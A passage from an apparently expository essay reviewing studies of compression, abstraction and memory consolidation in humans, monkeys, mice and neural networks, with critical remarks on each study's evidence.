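Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, changed the content of pretraining instead of its length. Their main task used eight drawings of bugs that differed in three two-valued features. One feature was enough to label six of the bugs correctly as good or bad, and the other two were exceptions. A learner who keeps only that feature has a one-bit code and gets 75% of the bugs right. The correct label is also one bit, but working it out requires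 all three features, so a learner who has stopped attending to the other two can't find the better code.

Before this task, 1,027 people learned to classify a different set of bugs. Some needed only one feature, while others had to combine two. Rubruck and colleagues gave the same sequences of trials to networks and measured how many dimensions their codes used with the participation ratio,

(Σ v)² / Σ v²,

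where v is the variance along each main direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 3 if it is spread equally over three. It was 1.09 after one-feature pretraining and 2.93 after two-feature pretraining.

In the main task, some learners saw rules and exceptions mixed throughout, and others were introduced to the exceptions gradually. The table gives the percentage of learners whose answers in the final block best fitted the rule plus its exceptions.

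| Pretraining | Mixed throughout | Exceptions introduced gradually |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 41.7 | 78.8 |
| Two features | 51.4 | 73.4 |

People who had learned the simpler rule were less likely to master the exceptions when their later training was mixed, but they caught up when it was gradual.

A control experiment links this pattern in the networks to the representation. The gradual order improved accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points after one-feature pretraining and by 1.8 points after two-feature pretraining. When Rubruck and colleagues froze the hidden layer at its random starting weights, so that pretraining could change only the readout, the improvements were almost equal, at 11.1 and 11.3 points.

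No such control is possible in people. The experiment shows that the kind of pretraining affects them, but the two-feature rule was also harder to learn, which could have influenced their later strategies. Rubruck and colleagues estimated compression from response times, because people respond more slowly when a feature they are attending to has changed since the last trial. People who had focused more on the one relevant feature benefited more from the gradual order. This is a correlation, and people may ignore a feature that their brains still represent.

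Some causal evidence suggests that people learn better when a task can be compressed. An experiment in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) kept the number of goal images and how often they appeared the same across conditions, but in one condition a simple rule could summarise which goals earned a reward. The 51 participants included in the analysis learned better in that condition. However, the experiment varied the task, not the learner's representation, and did not test transfer.

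### Abstract codes that keep the details

Brain imaging shows compression more directly. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex compression during concept learning* (Mack, Preston and Love, 2020) found that activity in this region lost dimensions as people learned concepts. A review, *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022), describes a task in which the relevant feature depended on the context. Early visual cortex represented the features in the same grid in every context, while part of the prefrontal cortex had a separate arrangement for each one. One brain region can therefore compress information that another keeps. Like Rajpal and Goodman's rat recordings, these results are correlational.

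They also leave open whether a code is useful in new conditions because it has lost information. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, proposed a test that does not depend on how much information a code has lost. They train a linear decoder to read a variable from neural activity in some conditions, then test it in conditions left out of training. If the decoder still works, they call the variable abstract.

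The two-bit image shows why a code can pass this test without discarding anything. Suppose all four kinds of image are equally common, so that keeping both animal and background takes 2 bits. We train a decoder to distinguish cows from camels on grass and test it on sand. The last two columns show whether other linear decoders, trained on all four kinds of image, could read the background or tell whether animal and background match.

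| Arrangement of the codes | Bits | Animal, tested on sand | Background | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point for each animal | 1 | Correct | No | No |
| Corners of a square | 2 | Correct | Yes | No |
| Square with one corner slightly raised | 2 | Correct | Yes | Yes |
| Random positions, many neurons | 2 | Chance, on average | Yes | Yes |

The two squares pass the same test as the first code, although only the first code has discarded the background. In both squares, the direction from cow to camel is roughly the same on grass as on sand, so the decoder's boundary still separates the two animals. Random positions carry as much information as the squares but lack this regularity.

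Bernardi and colleagues looked for such arrangements in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four familiar images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image reversed without warning, which created two contexts and eight conditions. Once the monkeys discovered a switch, they responded correctly more often than chance to images they had not yet seen since the switch. They may have been using an abstract idea of context, though Bernardi and colleagues note that a large table of memorised trial sequences could produce the same behaviour.

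The recordings covered 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Eight conditions can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. Linear decoders could read most of these divisions in every region, but only a few passed the transfer test. Just before an image appeared, context and the previous trial's reward were abstract in all three regions. Average decoding accuracy over the 35 divisions was between 70% and 75%, significantly higher than a perfectly regular, box-like arrangement would allow. The codes therefore resembled the square with a raised corner more than the single points. They were abstract but still held many distinctions beyond those needed to represent the abstract variables.

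After the image appeared, a decoder could identify the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but a decoder trained on only some conditions did no better than chance on the others.

Bernardi and colleagues also linked the arrangement to behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, the accuracy of transferred context decoders was 10.7 points lower in the hippocampus and 6.9 and 6.5 points lower in the two prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell by 5 to 7 points, but these estimates were much more uncertain and the declines were not significant. The lack of a significant change suggests that the arrangement matters more than the amount of information. However, ordinary and transferred decoding fell by almost the same amount in the prefrontal areas, so the monkeys may have had less information about the context when they made mistakes.

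These recordings can't show that an abstract code causes good performance. The test conditions were also new only to the decoder, because the monkeys had practised all of them many times. In *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, mice faced new problems that had the same structure as earlier ones but a different physical layout, and they improved from one problem to the next. Neurons in their medial prefrontal cortex kept similar codes across problems, while the hippocampal codes depended more on the details of each one. The shared prefrontal code may explain the transfer, but experimenters would have to disrupt it to test this.

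### Sequences with gaps

Another way to form an abstraction is to replace part of a sequence with a variable that can stand for several things. *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences* (Wu, Dayan and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that learns this way. The model joins letters that often occur together into chunks, and groups chunks that appear in the same surroundings into a variable. For example, if ABC and DC both occur between A and ED, the model creates a variable V that can stand for either. It can then use A–V–ED as a longer chunk and build further variables from it.

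Each variable leaves something unspecified. If V can stand for either ABC or DC, and both are equally common, recording only V loses 1 bit. As the model added layers of abstraction, its chunks covered longer stretches of a sequence but left more unspecified. It also assigned higher probabilities to new sequences. A version that learned chunks but no variables improved too, but levelled off at a worse score.

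Part of this advantage may come from how Wu and colleagues calculated the score. They used the probabilities of the units into which the model divides a sequence, and a variable is more common than any one of the chunks it stands for. Leaving a detail open can therefore raise the score even if the model predicts that detail no better.

They compared the model with 112 people who memorised sequences of 12 colours. A control group saw the same sequence on all 40 training trials. The other group's sequences followed the pattern BXDF DXBF FXDB, where B, D and F each stand for one colour and each X could be any of three colours. In the transfer test, both groups had to recall sequences with the pattern DXBF FXDB BXFD, and the group that had trained with varying colours was faster. The surprise the model computed for each sequence correlated with people's recall times, at 0.86 in training and 0.70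 in the transfer test, though practice would reduce both surprise and recall times.

Because Wu and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, the difference in speed is good evidence that training with gaps helped, but it is weaker evidence that people had stored variables. The first eight positions of the new pattern repeat the last eight of the old one, and the new sequences were also easier for the version of the model without variables after training with gaps. People had to recall the colours in the gaps, so they could not discard them. At most, they could separate the fixed part of the sequence from the part that changed.

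GPT-2 and several versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 received the same sequences, written as letters in a prompt. The kind of training sequence made no difference to how well they predicted the new sequences. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so this is not good evidence about current language models.

### Which memories to consolidate

The gaps in Wu and colleagues' sequences were unpredictable, and a brain has a theoretical reason to treat unpredictable details differently. The hippocampus stores experiences quickly, and the neocortex learns from them slowly in a process called consolidation. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that consolidating everything can make predictions worse.

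In their model, a "teacher", which represents the environment, generates examples from a fixed rule plus noise. A "notebook", which represents the hippocampus, stores the examples and replays them to a "student", a simple network that represents the neocortex. Without noise, more replay always improved the student's predictions on new examples. With moderate noise, they improved at first and then got worse as the student learned the noise too.

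A single number is enough to show why. Suppose the true value has an average of zero and a variance of 1, and the memory of it contains noise of variance n. If the student moves a fraction s of the way from zero to the remembered value, its expected squared error is

(1 − s)² + s²n.

With n = 0.25, copying the memory completely gives an error of 0.25, but stopping at s = 0.8 gives 0.20. With n = 20, copying it completely gives an error of 20, compared with 1 for learning nothing. In that case, moving more than about a tenth of the way is worse than not learning.

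Sun and colleagues therefore propose that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as this improves generalisation. In their example, a girl spends a day at a lake with her father. Her neocortex should learn that birds fly and that strawberries taste sweet, but not that her father's shirt was the same colour as the strawberries. Her hippocampus can keep that coincidence as part of her memory of the day, so the brain as a whole retains the detail, much as an engineer might keep the original images in case a later task needs them.

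In this theory, consolidation depends on whether a relationship is predictable, regardless of how detailed it is. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is arbitrary but reliable, so it should be consolidated. The same principle doesn't protect against a misleading background, because a child who has seen cows only in pastures should also consolidate the link between cows and grass. In the model, "new" examples always come from the same teacher as the training examples, so better generalisation means less overfitting, not robustness to distribution shift.

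Sun and colleagues say that existing findings on memory loss fit the theory only under assumptions about how predictable the earlier experiments were. A direct test would vary predictability and measure how much the brain consolidates.

Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Why the Brain Consolidates*, connect consolidation more closely to the information bottleneck. They start from a bound of the same form as Kawaguchi and colleagues' and propose that consolidation reduces its I(X;Z|Y) term, where X is an experience, Z the memory of it and Y the outcome. In simulations on five image datasets, a small network repeatedly revised stored codes without seeing the images again. Accuracy on new images rose, and the gap between training and test accuracy shrank. In a second model, replay helped codes with at least 256 dimensions but made little difference below 64, where the narrow code already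 limited overfitting.

Fountas and colleagues report that revision reduced information about the image and increased information about the label. Revising a stored code cannot add information about a new image's label, so the second claim can't be literally true. Their estimate was a lower bound based on classification errors, and it could rise because the label had become easier to read from the code. As with the monkeys' neurons, a better arrangement of the information could explain at least part of the improvement.

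They predict that disrupting replay during sleep would leave irrelevant detail in memories and cause overfitting. This experiment would manipulate the proposed cause of compression, but it would need to rule out the other ways disturbed sleep can impair memory.
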